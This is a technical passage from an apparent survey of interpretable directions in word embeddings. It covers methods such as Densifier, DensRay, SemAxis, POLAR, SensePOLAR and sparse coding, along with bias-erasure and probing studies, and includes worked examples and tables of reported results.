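The matrix A is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that A only stretches, shrinks or flips. Let c₁, c₂, … be the coordinates of *q* along these eigenvectors, and λ₁, λ₂, … the matching eigenvalues, with the largest first. Then qᵀAq = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, and the squares c₁², c₂², … add up to 1 because *q* has length 1. So qᵀAq is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on λ₁, so the best axis is the top eigenvector of A. The best second axis at right angles to it is the next eigenvector.

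Take two positive words at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and two negative words at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). There are four pairs with different labels:

| Positive word | Negative word | Difference | Squared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 0) | 2.56 and 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.56 and 1.44 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) | 2.56 and 1.44 |
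| (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, 0) | 2.56 and 0 |

The squares average 2.56 on the first coordinate and 0.72 on the second. The products of the two coordinates are 0, 1.92, −1.92 and 0, which cancel. The two pairs with the same label both have the difference (0, 1.2), so their squares average 0 and 1.44. Subtracting these averages from the first two gives A = diag(2.56, −0.72), a matrix with these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The top eigenvector is the first axis, with a score of 2.56. A direction halfway between the axes would score 0.92. The second axis scores −0.72 because words with the same label differ more on it than words with different labels.

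In the example, the average positive word is (0.8, 0) and the average negative word is (−0.8, 0), so the averages differ by (1.6, 0), and the square of 1.6 is 2.56. This is no coincidence. When both labels have equally many words, the spread within the groups enters both halves of A and almost cancels. With thousands of words, A is then practically the difference between the two group averages, multiplied by itself. On a large balanced lexicon, DensRay therefore returns nearly the line from the average negative word to the average positive word. Polar axes apply the same subtraction to a single pair of opposites.

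### How well the axes predict new words

Rothe and colleagues tested Densifier by training it on part of a lexicon and using the labelled axis to rank the held-out words. They compared this ranking with the lexicon's labels using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Most of the lexicons have only two labels, so many pairs are tied. With the usual correction for ties, even a perfect axis can't score above about 0.71 on such a lexicon.

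| Property | Language and source of the embedding | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | English, Twitter | 0.661 |
| Sentiment | German, web | 0.654 |
| Sentiment | English, news | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | Czech, web | 0.580 |
| Sentiment | Spanish, web | 0.563 |
| Sentiment | French, web | 0.544 |
| Concreteness | English, news | 0.623 |
| Frequency | French, web | 0.460 |
| Frequency | English, news | 0.361 |

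The words at the ends of these axes are easy to interpret. On the concreteness axis, one end includes *tree*, *truck* and *kitchen*, and the other includes *fundamental*, *obvious* and *legitimate*. The positive end of the Twitter sentiment axis includes *#blessed* and *#happy*, although the training lexicon contained no hashtags.

The frequency axis did much worse, even though some words appeared in both the training and test sets. Rothe and colleagues suggest this is because embeddings model contexts, and a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one. The test may also be harder, because they trained the axis to separate the 2,000 most frequent words from words ranked 20,000 to 22,000 but tested it on rankings within the top 5,000.

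Densifier needs only a few hundred labelled words, as its results levelled off at about 300. An axis trained on only 77 words still scored 0.627 in a public competition on the sentiment of Twitter words and phrases, about level with the winning system's 0.626. With its full lexicon, Densifier scored 0.654. Starting from a smaller embedding gave a worse axis, with a τ of 0.568 from a 60-dimensional Twitter embedding compared with 0.661 from a 400-dimensional one.

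Rothe and colleagues also report that one ultradense axis predicted sentiment about as well as a larger ultradense subspace, whereas predictions from principal components got worse below 100 dimensions and those from raw coordinates got worse below 200. To score a subspace with several axes, they fitted a linear map from those axes to a sentiment scale. The output of such a map depends only on position along one direction in the subspace, so one direction is always enough for a linear predictor. The experiment therefore mainly shows that Densifier finds a good one.

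A neural network is a harder test because it can combine the axes in non-linear ways. Rothe and colleagues trained one convolutional network to classify English tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and another to classify Czech film reviews.

| Dimensions | Accuracy, tweets | Accuracy, film reviews | Tweets per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (original) | 66.6% | 80.3% | 4 |
| 40 (ultradense) | 66.2% | 80.3% | 85 |
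| 4 (ultradense) | 64.6% | 77.1% | 178 |

Neither drop in accuracy on the tweets is statistically significant. With 40 dimensions, the network lost almost no accuracy and trained about 21 times as fast. These results support the hypothesis for sentiment, but the networks also received scores from sentiment lexicons as input, so the embedding wasn't their only source of sentiment information.

Dufter and Schütze repeated the lexicon experiments after removing duplicates, neutral words and the overlap between training and test sets. Averaged over eight tasks, Densifier reached a τ of 0.580 and DensRay 0.581, so squaring the distances did not hurt performance. DensRay was more stable. With 40 random training lexicons of each size, Densifier's performance collapsed on at least one lexicon of 512 words and at least one of 2,048. Leaving out the re-orthogonalisation prevented these collapses.

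But a linear support vector machine (SVM) beat both, with an average of 0.618. An SVM is a standard classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary can serve as the labelled axis. Its lead over DensRay was largest in French (0.565 to 0.471) and nearly zero on English news (0.625 to 0.623). An SVM can tilt its axis away from the line between the group averages if this separates the words better, which may explain the difference. The three methods find different axes for the same property, and the best one depends on its purpose.

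### Calculating along a labelled axis

If sentiment has its own axis, changing a word's value on that axis should change its sentiment but not the rest of its meaning. Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, tried this with Densifier. To find an antonym, they flip the sign of the word's sentiment value, keep all other coordinates and look up the nearest word, which should turn *hate* into *love*. Setting the value to zero should give a neutral word, and changing it gradually should give a spectrum such as *hate, dislike, like, love*.

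The approach helped distinguish antonyms from synonyms, which is hard with ordinary embeddings because opposites occur in similar contexts. A classifier using three cosine distances (on the sentiment axis, on the other axes and in the whole space) found 88 percent of the antonyms in the test set, while an earlier system found 58 percent at about the same precision.

Rothe and Schütze also compared the order of words along the axis with the order in a thesaurus that lists shades of meaning between opposites. The rank correlation averaged 0.59, with a high of 0.84 for *beautiful* to *ugly* and a low of 0.13 for *fat* to *skinny*. They think the correlation is low for *fat* to *skinny* because both ends are negative, so the spectrum doesn't run from positive to negative. When they split that spectrum into two halves, the correlation rose to 0.67. Words can be opposites without differing in sentiment,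 and an axis trained on sentiment labels captures only the difference in sentiment.

A property with many values needs more axes. Part of speech was given eight, and swapping only those coordinates between words solved 44 percent of a set of word-form analogies, such as getting from *symbolize* to *symbol*, compared with 26 percent for ordinary vector arithmetic. The paper acknowledges that the approach assumes the embedding already encodes the properties linearly.

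### Whether the property leaves the other axes

Rothe and colleagues write that the transformed embedding concentrates all the relevant information in the ultradense subspace, which is a stronger claim than saying that one axis measures the property. Their objective doesn't enforce this, because it rewards separation on the labelled axis but doesn't penalize separation on the others. Rotation keeps the axes at right angles, but the words' values on different axes can still be strongly correlated.

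One can test the claim by deleting the labelled axis and looking for the property in what is left. Dufter and Schütze used DensRay to find a gender axis, and compared occupation words with *man* and *woman* before and after removing it. Before the removal, *actress* leaned most towards *woman*, with a cosine of 0.46 with *woman* and 0.23 with *man*. Afterwards the largest gap in that direction was 0.11, for *lawyer*. The largest gap towards *man* fell from 0.18 to 0.08, although four of the five most male-leaning occupations (*hitman, skipper, marksman* and *maestro*) stayed in the top five. Dufter and Schütze claim only that this removes part of the gender information, and they left a quantitative test to future work. The cosine comparison is also easy to pass, since *man* and *woman* differ mostly along the kind of axis that was deleted.

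Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already run a tougher test on two similar methods. The first (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) sets every neutral word's value on a gender direction to zero. The second trains GloVe from the start to put gender into the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took words that leaned strongly along the original *he* − *she* direction, excluding words such as *mother* that are gendered by definition, and checked whether they could still tell from the treated vectors which way each word had leaned.

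| Test | First method: before and after | Second method: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters without labels | 99.9% and 92.5% | 100% and 85.6% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 words, tested on 4,000 | 98.3% and 88.9% | 98.7% and 96.5% |

*Nurse* was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Deleting one coordinate barely changes most distances between words, so words that had similar gender associations stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They didn't test DensRay, but the objection applies to any method that deletes a single axis and leaves the others unchanged.

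Some of what remains may be due to deleting the wrong line. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a property from a representation, proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vectors of the labelled groups are equal. For two groups, deleting the line between the averages makes them equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this in experiments on gender, where a single projection along the difference of averages blocked linear classifiers. *Null It Out* (2020) had used 35 rounds of training a classifier and deleting its direction, but the rounds after the first eight or so had much the same effect as random projections. Bolukbasi and colleagues had taken their direction from ten pairs of gendered words, a direction that needn't match the difference between the averages of thousands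 of other words.

So a single axis, if chosen correctly, can hold all the information about a two-valued property that a linear classifier can use, and DensRay with balanced labels comes close to finding this axis. Removing the information also seems to do little harm to the embedding. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), an embedding's scores on four word similarity tests stayed the same or rose slightly after a related method had erased gender.

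Non-linear predictors can still recover the property. Suppose that, on some remaining axis, half of the female-leaning words are at 1 and half at −1, while all the male-leaning words are at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing from the axis, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could draw curved boundaries, so their accuracies don't show how much of the remaining information was linear. *LEACE* includes the conjecture that blocking every non-linear predictor without destroying the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

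He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the linear guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages, and only for that data as a whole. They erased information about whether a chest tube was present from embeddings of chest X-rays, but could still detect the tube when they compared only patients with the same diagnosis. By analogy, word embeddings might show no overall gender difference but still reveal gender among the names of sports, for example.

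### Readable does not mean special

A successful labelled axis shows that a linear method can extract the property from the embedding, not that the embedding is organised around that axis. Suppose we draw a random direction through a 300-dimensional embedding and label each word by the side on which it falls. Densifier or an SVM will recover that direction from enough labelled words and predict the labels of new words well, because the labels are linear by construction. This works for every direction in the space, and the sentiment axis differs from nearly all of them in having labels that mean something to people.

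The same relation can also have more than one linear description. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, represented relations between words either by adding a fixed vector or by applying an orthogonal matrix to the whole space. Over 14 kinds of analogy, addition was right 78 percent of the time and the orthogonal matrices 76 percent. This shows that a single gender axis isn't the only simple way to represent gender. It isn't evidence that rotation describes embeddings better than addition, because he fitted the matrices to imitate the addition.

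Good separation of the training words is even weaker evidence. With 300 coordinates, a flat boundary can split almost any 301 words according to their labels, even if the labels are random. For 602 words with random labels, the chance that such a boundary exists is still one half. A good Densifier axis can be trained on 300 words, which is within this range, so only its performance on other words counts as evidence.

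*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this worry into a standard check for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a representation. For each real task, Hewitt and Liang built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

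They tested this on ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the control labels right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 percent of the real tags right, but also 92.8 percent of the control labels, so its high accuracy on the real tags reveals much less about ELMo. This favours linear axes over more flexible probes, although even the linear probe could memorise a good deal.

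Control labels matter most when the same words occur in training and testing, as they do in running text. A word embedding has only one vector for each word, so if the test words are new, training can't help predict their random labels. Dufter and Schütze used separate word lists for training and testing, which already rules out memorisation.

Researchers still use the check, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task imitates the real task poorly, because it gives *love* the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control labels fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The score therefore depends on both the representation and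 the probe's capacity to memorise. A random direction would also pass the check, because a linear probe could predict labels derived from it almost perfectly and would do much worse on the control labels, so its selectivity would be high.

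## Axes defined by pairs of opposites

Densifier builds an axis from a few hundred labelled words. An axis can also be built from just two words with opposite meanings, one for each end. Subtracting the vector of *cold* from the vector of *hot* gives a direction, and anyone who knows the two words can guess what it should measure.

The idea comes from the *semantic differential*, a questionnaire that the psychologist Charles Osgood developed in the 1950s. Respondents rate a word such as *love* on a series of seven-point scales, each running between two opposite words. Either end of a scale indicates a strong association with the word there, and the midpoint indicates no clear association with either word. Osgood and his colleagues ran factor analyses on large sets of these ratings and kept finding the same three factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active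 or passive). People's ratings on different scales must overlap heavily, since about three numbers can summarize dozens of scales with little loss.

### Scoring words on one scale at a time

The simplest way to use opposites on an embedding is to score words on each axis independently of the others. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) average the vectors of the words at each pole, subtract one average from the other, and score every word by its cosine with the result. They built 732 axes from pairs of opposites in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, after crowd workers confirmed that the words were opposites.

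SemAxis was tested on sentiment, with ten positive and ten negative words as poles. The measure was the chance that a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one. SemAxis reached 92.2 percent on standard English and 90.0 percent on Twitter, slightly ahead of Densifier with the same twenty words (91.0 and 88.5 percent). With only one word at each pole, the results depended heavily on the choice of words. The pair *good* and *bad* gave 92.4 percent, but *happy* and *evil* gave 67.2 percent, and the average over 100 such pairs was 78.2 percent. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word raised the average to 80.6 percent and the worst result to above 71 percent.

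Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested many more properties in *Semantic projection*. Their size axis is the average of the nine differences between the vectors for *large, big, huge* and those for *small, little, tiny*, and a word's size score is the dot product of its vector with that average. They compared such scores in GloVe with ratings by about 25 people for each of 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size. The median correlation was 0.47. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender, and the lowest was −0.15, for cities by cost. Correcting for disagreement among the raters raised the median to 0.61.

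An axis needs words from both poles. When Grand and colleagues used only the words for the "more" end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "less" end it fell to 0. *Big* and *small* occur in similar contexts, so their vectors share much that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one from the other removes it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations* (2026) calls this closeness of opposites well documented for static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In Pythia, a family of language models, it found a modest distinction between synonyms and opposites at the embedding layer and none in the later layers.

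Subtracting one opposite from the other doesn't completely isolate the property. Each property in the GloVe data had nine difference vectors, and the cosine between one of them and the average of the other eight was only 0.53 on average. Much of a typical difference vector is therefore specific to the two words chosen, which fits the poor results for *happy* and *evil*.

### How POLAR builds a whole set of axes

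SemAxis adds scores to an embedding. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, replace the embedding's coordinates altogether. Their argument is that sparse and other unsupervised methods produce axes whose meaning a reader still has to work out, whereas an axis made from *cold* and *hot* has its name from the start. The method needs neither the training text nor any retraining, and works as follows:

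1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. For each pair of opposites, subtract one vector from the other.
3. Stack the N difference vectors as the rows of a matrix D, with one column for each dimension of the embedding.
4. For each word vector *w*, look for N numbers *p* that rebuild it as a weighted sum of the difference vectors, so that Dᵀp = w. These numbers are the word's new coordinates.
5. Compute them with the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, p = (Dᵀ)⁺w, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to matrices that aren't square.

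With fewer pairs than dimensions, a weighted sum usually can't reproduce the word vector exactly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the coordinates that come closest. With more pairs than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coordinates reproduce it exactly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Mathew and colleagues took 1,468 pairs from two existing collections of antonyms and applied them to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. (Word2vec's vocabulary lacked some of the words, which left 1,465.) Computing the pseudo-inverse took less than five seconds. They also tried three ways of choosing a smaller set:

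- choosing pairs at random;
- choosing the axes on which the vocabulary varies most;
- starting from the axis with the most variance and repeatedly adding the one most nearly at right angles to those already chosen.

The third rule, as printed, minimises the average signed dot product. This would favour a reversed copy of an existing axis over a perpendicular one, so the rule needs absolute values to work as described. The choice of rule made little difference except for small sets of axes, where random selection did worse. Most tasks needed 200 to 400 axes to perform nearly as well as the original embedding, and word analogies needed about 600.

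### Three axes in a plane

POLAR is overcomplete, with 1,468 axes for 300 dimensions, but it isn't sparse. An overcomplete set of axes can describe the same word using few axes or many. For example, suppose three pairs of opposites have the difference vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a word lies at (1, 1). The third axis alone describes the word exactly, as do the first two together and any coordinates of the form (t, t, 1 − t).

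| Coordinates | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The sum of squares is 2t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/3, so POLAR returns (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). One large coordinate adds more to the sum of squares than several small ones, so the pseudo-inverse spreads a word over every axis that points even partly in its direction. Minimising the sum of absolute values instead gives (0, 0, 1). Methods that learn a dictionary of directions typically penalise a sum of this kind to get sparse codes. The pseudo-inverse does not push coordinates to zero, although Mathew and colleagues write that POLAR "can be made very sparse".

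### Why 300 pairs are worse than 1,468

If the number of pairs is close to the number of dimensions, POLAR's coordinates become unreliable. Mathew and colleagues left the region around 300 pairs out of their plots for this reason. They attribute the problem to a loss of linear independence among the difference vectors, but the method fails even if the vectors are independent when some combination of them nearly cancels out.

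The axes (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) point in almost the same direction. A word at (1, 1) has coordinates −99 and 100 on them, and if it moves slightly, to (1, 1.01), its coordinates become −100 and 101. The axes therefore magnify a small error in the embedding about a hundredfold, and the large coordinates are not informative about the word. Adding a third axis at (0, 1) solves the problem. Many sets of coordinates then produce (1, 1), and the pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99.

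The same thing happens on a larger scale in 300 dimensions. One can measure the risk by how much more strongly D stretches some directions than others. For randomly chosen difference vectors, random matrix theory gives a ratio of about 10 with 200 pairs, typically around 1,000 with 300 pairs, and less than 3 with 1,468. The difference vectors of real opposites overlap more than random ones, so their ratios should be higher, but the peak at 300 has the same cause.

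### What the new coordinates preserve

Mathew and colleagues wanted to make embeddings more interpretable without losing performance, and they mostly succeeded. The table gives the accuracy before and after the transformation, which used 1,468 axes for GloVe and 1,465 for word2vec.

| Task | Word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| News: baseball or hockey | 0.947 → 0.922 | 0.951 → 0.951 |
| News: Christianity or atheism | 0.812 → 0.849 | 0.876 → 0.852 |
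| News: IBM or Mac | 0.737 → 0.717 | 0.804 → 0.802 |
| Grouping words in noun phrases | 0.792 → 0.761 | 0.764 → 0.757 |
| Type of question | 0.954 → 0.958 | 0.962 → 0.964 |
| Attribute that tells two things apart | 0.639 → 0.628 | 0.633 → 0.638 |
| Word analogies | 0.740 → 0.704 | 0.751 → 0.727 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.816 → 0.821 | 0.808 → 0.818 |

These results support using the coordinates, but they are not evidence that the axes' meanings match their names. If the difference vectors span the space, one can recover the original vector from the new coordinates, so a linear classifier has the same information as before. Coordinates built from 1,468 random directions should therefore perform about as well.

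Unlike a rotation, POLAR changes the cosines between word vectors. It improved GloVe's scores on seven of nine word-similarity tests, most of all on SimLex-999, where the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.374 to 0.455. It lowered Word2vec's scores on eight of the nine, with the largest drop from 0.635 to 0.554. The transformation can evidently correct distortions in one embedding but damage another.

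### Do people choose the same axes?

The word intrusion test checks whether the top words on an axis belong together. Mathew and colleagues instead evaluated POLAR by asking people which axes best describe a given word. They picked 100 words at random and showed three annotators ten axes for each. Five were the axes on which the word had the largest absolute values, and the other five were drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking. Each annotator selected the five axes that best characterised the word, and the votes gave a human ranking of the ten.

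The published score for *k* is the probability that POLAR's five axes include all of the top *k* in the human ranking. The chance levels confirm this reading. For *k* = 2, five axes chosen at random from the ten include both with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.22, and for *k* = 5, only one of the 252 possible sets of five is right.

| k | POLAR | Chance, as published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
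| 2 | 0.667 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.005 |

The axis that people liked best was one of POLAR's in nearly nine cases out of ten. All five axes matched in fewer than one in ten, but a single mismatch counts as a failure, and the chance level is only 0.4 percent. When the first four axes matched, the fifth did too in 39 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent by chance.

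The annotators agreed with each other on only 2.4 axes on average, and Mathew and colleagues conclude that judgments become subjective after the first two or three. It is hard to tell how much agreement this is, because three people choosing at random would all agree on 1.25 axes on average, while any two of them would agree on 2.5. With only three votes per axis, many axes must also tie, so their order in the human ranking is partly arbitrary.

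The comparison was also easy. It compared POLAR's top five axes with axes from the bottom half, so it can't show that they are the best five of 1,468. Annotators still preferred some axes from the bottom half. For *unlock*, they preferred *fee–freebie* and *power–weakness*, while POLAR's top five included *foolish–intelligent*, *fool–smart* and *curve–square*.

### The name of an axis and what it measures

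The axis names also need more interpretation than one would expect from the case for POLAR. POLAR's top axis for *phone* is *mobile–stationary*, presumably because of the phrase *mobile phone*. The top five for *star* include *actor–cameraman* and *darken–twinkle*, which Mathew and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that the method picks up several meanings. But the top five for *apple* include *company–loneliness*, and few readers would know what a high value on that axis means.

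POLAR's ranking may favour such odd pairs because it doesn't scale the difference vectors to a common length. With so many pairs in the set, doubling the length of one vector roughly doubles every word's coordinate on that axis. Unrelated words such as *company* and *loneliness* tend to lie further apart than true opposites such as *hot* and *cold*, so their axis gets larger values and is more likely to reach the top five. SemAxis avoids this by using cosines.

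Even with a well-chosen pair, a word's score depends on the words that appear near it, so it can differ from what people think of the thing the word names. An and colleagues found that *immigration* had a more positive score in a forum for supporters of Donald Trump than in one for supporters of Bernie Sanders. When they read the comments, they saw that Trump supporters often wrote that they "support" or "agree with" banning immigration.

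### Coordinates that depend on the other pairs

A more basic objection to POLAR is that a word's value on one axis depends on which other pairs are in the set. In the three-axis example, the word at (1, 1) has a value of 1 on the first axis when only the first two pairs are present, but 1/3 when the third is added, even though the word and the first pair are unchanged. With SemAxis, the score on the first axis is 0.71 in both cases.

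Near-synonyms cause the same problem. Suppose the set has two temperature pairs, both at (1, 0), and one size pair at (0, 1). The word at (1, 1) gets 0.5 on each temperature axis and 1 on the size axis, so size appears to be its main property only because the set has fewer size pairs. This matters for the human test because it ranked axes by absolute value.

The general formula shows where the dependence comes from. If the difference vectors span the space, the coordinate on axis *i* is

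pᵢ = dᵢ · (G⁻¹w), with G = DᵀD

where dᵢ is the difference vector of pair *i*. G sums up all the pairs, and its inverse shrinks the directions that many pairs share. A plain dot product dᵢ · w has no such correction, so over the whole set it counts shared directions many times. Neither choice keeps the original cosines in general.

In POLAR's defence, its coordinates are weights that together rebuild the word vector, and weights in any description with several parts depend on the other parts. Using the same list of pairs for every word makes words comparable with each other, but it doesn't make values on different axes comparable, as the temperature example shows.

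### Words with no place on the scale

Many properties apply to only some words. Grand and colleagues had nine categories and seventeen properties, which makes 153 combinations, but judged only 56 suitable. One can rate sports by danger but not by size, and first names by gender but not by temperature. The researchers then dropped four more combinations, including clothing by size, because human raters barely agreed on them.

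POLAR gives every word a value on every axis, even when the axis is irrelevant to the word. Ideally, an irrelevant axis would have a value near zero, but so would an axis on which the word really is in the middle. *Lukewarm* and *algebra* could both be at zero on *cold–hot*, *lukewarm* because it is between the two and *algebra* because it has no temperature. The middle space in Osgood's questionnaire has the same ambiguity. Looking only at a word's top five axes hides most of the irrelevant ones, but it also hides the cases where being in the middle is informative.

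Conversely, some meanings have no opposite. The toy embedding in the first section had an axis for animals, but no English word is the opposite of *animal*. A list of opposites can cover such categories only with arbitrary contrasts, such as *sea–sky* in POLAR's list.

### Separate axes for separate senses

Axes can get misleading names when words have several senses. *Right* is the opposite of both *left* and *wrong*, but a static embedding has only one vector for it. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. It takes pairs of opposite senses from the dictionary WordNet and represents each sense by averaging the word's BERT vectors across WordNet's example sentences for that sense. The remaining steps are the same as in POLAR. Of more than 6,000 pairs in WordNet, 1,763 had example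 sentences for both senses, and each of these gives one axis, compared with BERT's 768 dimensions.

This separates axes that POLAR would merge. *Coal* and *milk* are far apart on the colour axis *black–white*, while both are correctly near zero on the ethnicity axis *black–white*. Given a word's top ten axes and its scores on them, people identified which of two senses was meant in about 95 percent of cases, although Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand.

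Replacing BERT's output with the new coordinates and retraining the final layers barely changed its results on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, most scores fell by less than two percent, but two fell by about five percent. A repeat of POLAR's human test with 15 words gave 0.876 for k = 1, 0.558 for k = 2 and 0.093 for k = 5. The sample is small, but the results are similar to POLAR's.

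SensePOLAR doesn't solve the other problems. Engler and colleagues report that *doctor* lies far towards *guilty* on the *innocent*–*guilty* scale, and suggest that people write more about guilty doctors than innocent ones. They also found that adding pairs doesn't always help, and they had no way to determine the best number of pairs.

### Overlapping scales in large language models

Work on newer models has returned to single scales and to Osgood's finding that they overlap. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built 28 axes in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models, each the average of ten pairs of opposites. The positions of 301 words on these axes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Many axes had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 with each other, and axes that were closer in the embedding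 tended to match scales on which people gave similar ratings (a correlation of 0.76). Three principal components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the words' scores. The first was clearly evaluation and the third roughly activity, but the second was closer to vividness than to potency.

In SemAxis, by contrast, the 732 axes had an average absolute cosine of 0.062, little more than the 0.046 expected of random directions in 300 dimensions. An and colleagues took this as a sign that their axes cover diverse meanings. The average may be low partly because the difference between two single words is noisy, which hides the overlap between axes. Averaging ten pairs removes much of that noise.

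In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found the same pattern inside Llama and Qwen models, using 32 axes and 360 words. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. They also showed that the overlap between axes affects the models' output. When they pushed a word's internal vector along one axis, the model's ratings of the word on other axes also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Pushing *piano* toward *beautiful*, for example, should also make the model more likely to call it soft.

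If the overlap reflects how people use these words, removing it should make the scores agree less with human ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by whitening the embedding before building the axes, and the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. POLAR's G⁻¹ similarly shrinks the directions that many pairs of opposites share, the largest of which is probably evaluation. Plain projections may therefore match people's ratings on a given scale better than POLAR's coordinates do, even though POLAR improved GloVe's overall word similarities.

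## Sparse expansion into more axes than dimensions

Like POLAR, sparse coding can use more axes than the embedding has dimensions. But it learns the axes from the embedding instead of taking them from a list of opposite words, and it sets most of each word's values to zero.

A 300-dimensional embedding has 300 coordinates under every rotation, but a language has many thousands of meanings, and each word involves only a few of them. *Trumpet*, for example, relates to music and brass but not to tax law or football. If the embedding stores more than 300 meanings, no rotation can give each one its own axis, so some axes have to mix unrelated meanings. Sparse expansion uses more axes, which leaves room for each meaning to have its own. The description of a single word stays short because nearly all its values are zero.

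### Three groups in a plane

A small example shows that a better rotation wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the word vectors in a two-dimensional embedding all have length 1 and fall into three groups, with animals at 0 degrees, riding gear at 60 degrees and tools at 120 degrees. The table shows one word from each group.

| Word | Coordinates | Row complexity | Row complexity after a 15-degree turn | Code with three atoms |
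|---|---|---|---|---|
| *horse* | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | (1, 0, 0) |
| *saddle* | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.375 | 0.125 | (0, 1, 0) |
| *hammer* | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.375 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Total | | 0.75 | 0.75 | |

The total is the same at every angle. A word at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so its row complexity is

2 cos²θ sin²θ = ¼ (1 − cos 4θ)

The other two words are at θ + 60° and θ + 120°, so the three cosines are cos 4θ, cos(4θ + 240°) and cos(4θ + 480°). These angles are evenly spaced around a circle, so the cosines add up to zero and the total is always ¾. Quartimax minimises row complexity, so all rotations are equally good by that criterion. The column complexity is also the same at every angle, 2.25, so varimax and the other Crawford-Ferguson criteria don't favour any rotation either. Some other criterion might put an axis through one group, but two perpendicular axes can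 pass through only one of the three. Oblique axes can pass through two, but representing the third group then takes both axes.

A *dictionary* with three members, called *atoms*, solves the problem by having one atom point at each group, so that every word has a single non-zero number. *Saddle* can also be written as the sum of the *horse* and *hammer* atoms, but a penalty on the sum of the numbers' absolute values selects the single atom, as in the three-axis example for POLAR.

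Someone who favours rotation could reply that the second description of *saddle* is the better one, since riding gear is equipment for animals. Axes can be combined, as *cars* and *italian* were for *Ferrari* in the ICA example, so an embedding can represent more concepts than it has dimensions without needing more axes. For the capacity argument to work, the embedding must have more than 300 directions whose meanings are not simple combinations of each other.

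### Learning the dictionary

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, learned such dictionaries from finished embeddings. Write xᵢ for the dense vector of word *i*, D for the matrix with the atoms as its columns, and aᵢ for the word's *sparse code*, which has one number per atom. The method looks for the dictionary and codes that minimise

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² + λ ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ ‖D‖²

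The first term is the squared distance between the word's vector and the weighted sum of atoms that should rebuild it.

The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. It makes small coefficients exactly zero. For example, if an atom points in the same direction as a word vector of length 1 and λ is 0.2, the best coefficient minimises (1 − a)² + 0.2a, which gives a = 0.9. The penalty lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9, which introduces some error because the rebuilt vector is too short. The same penalty would set any coefficient below 0.1 to zero.

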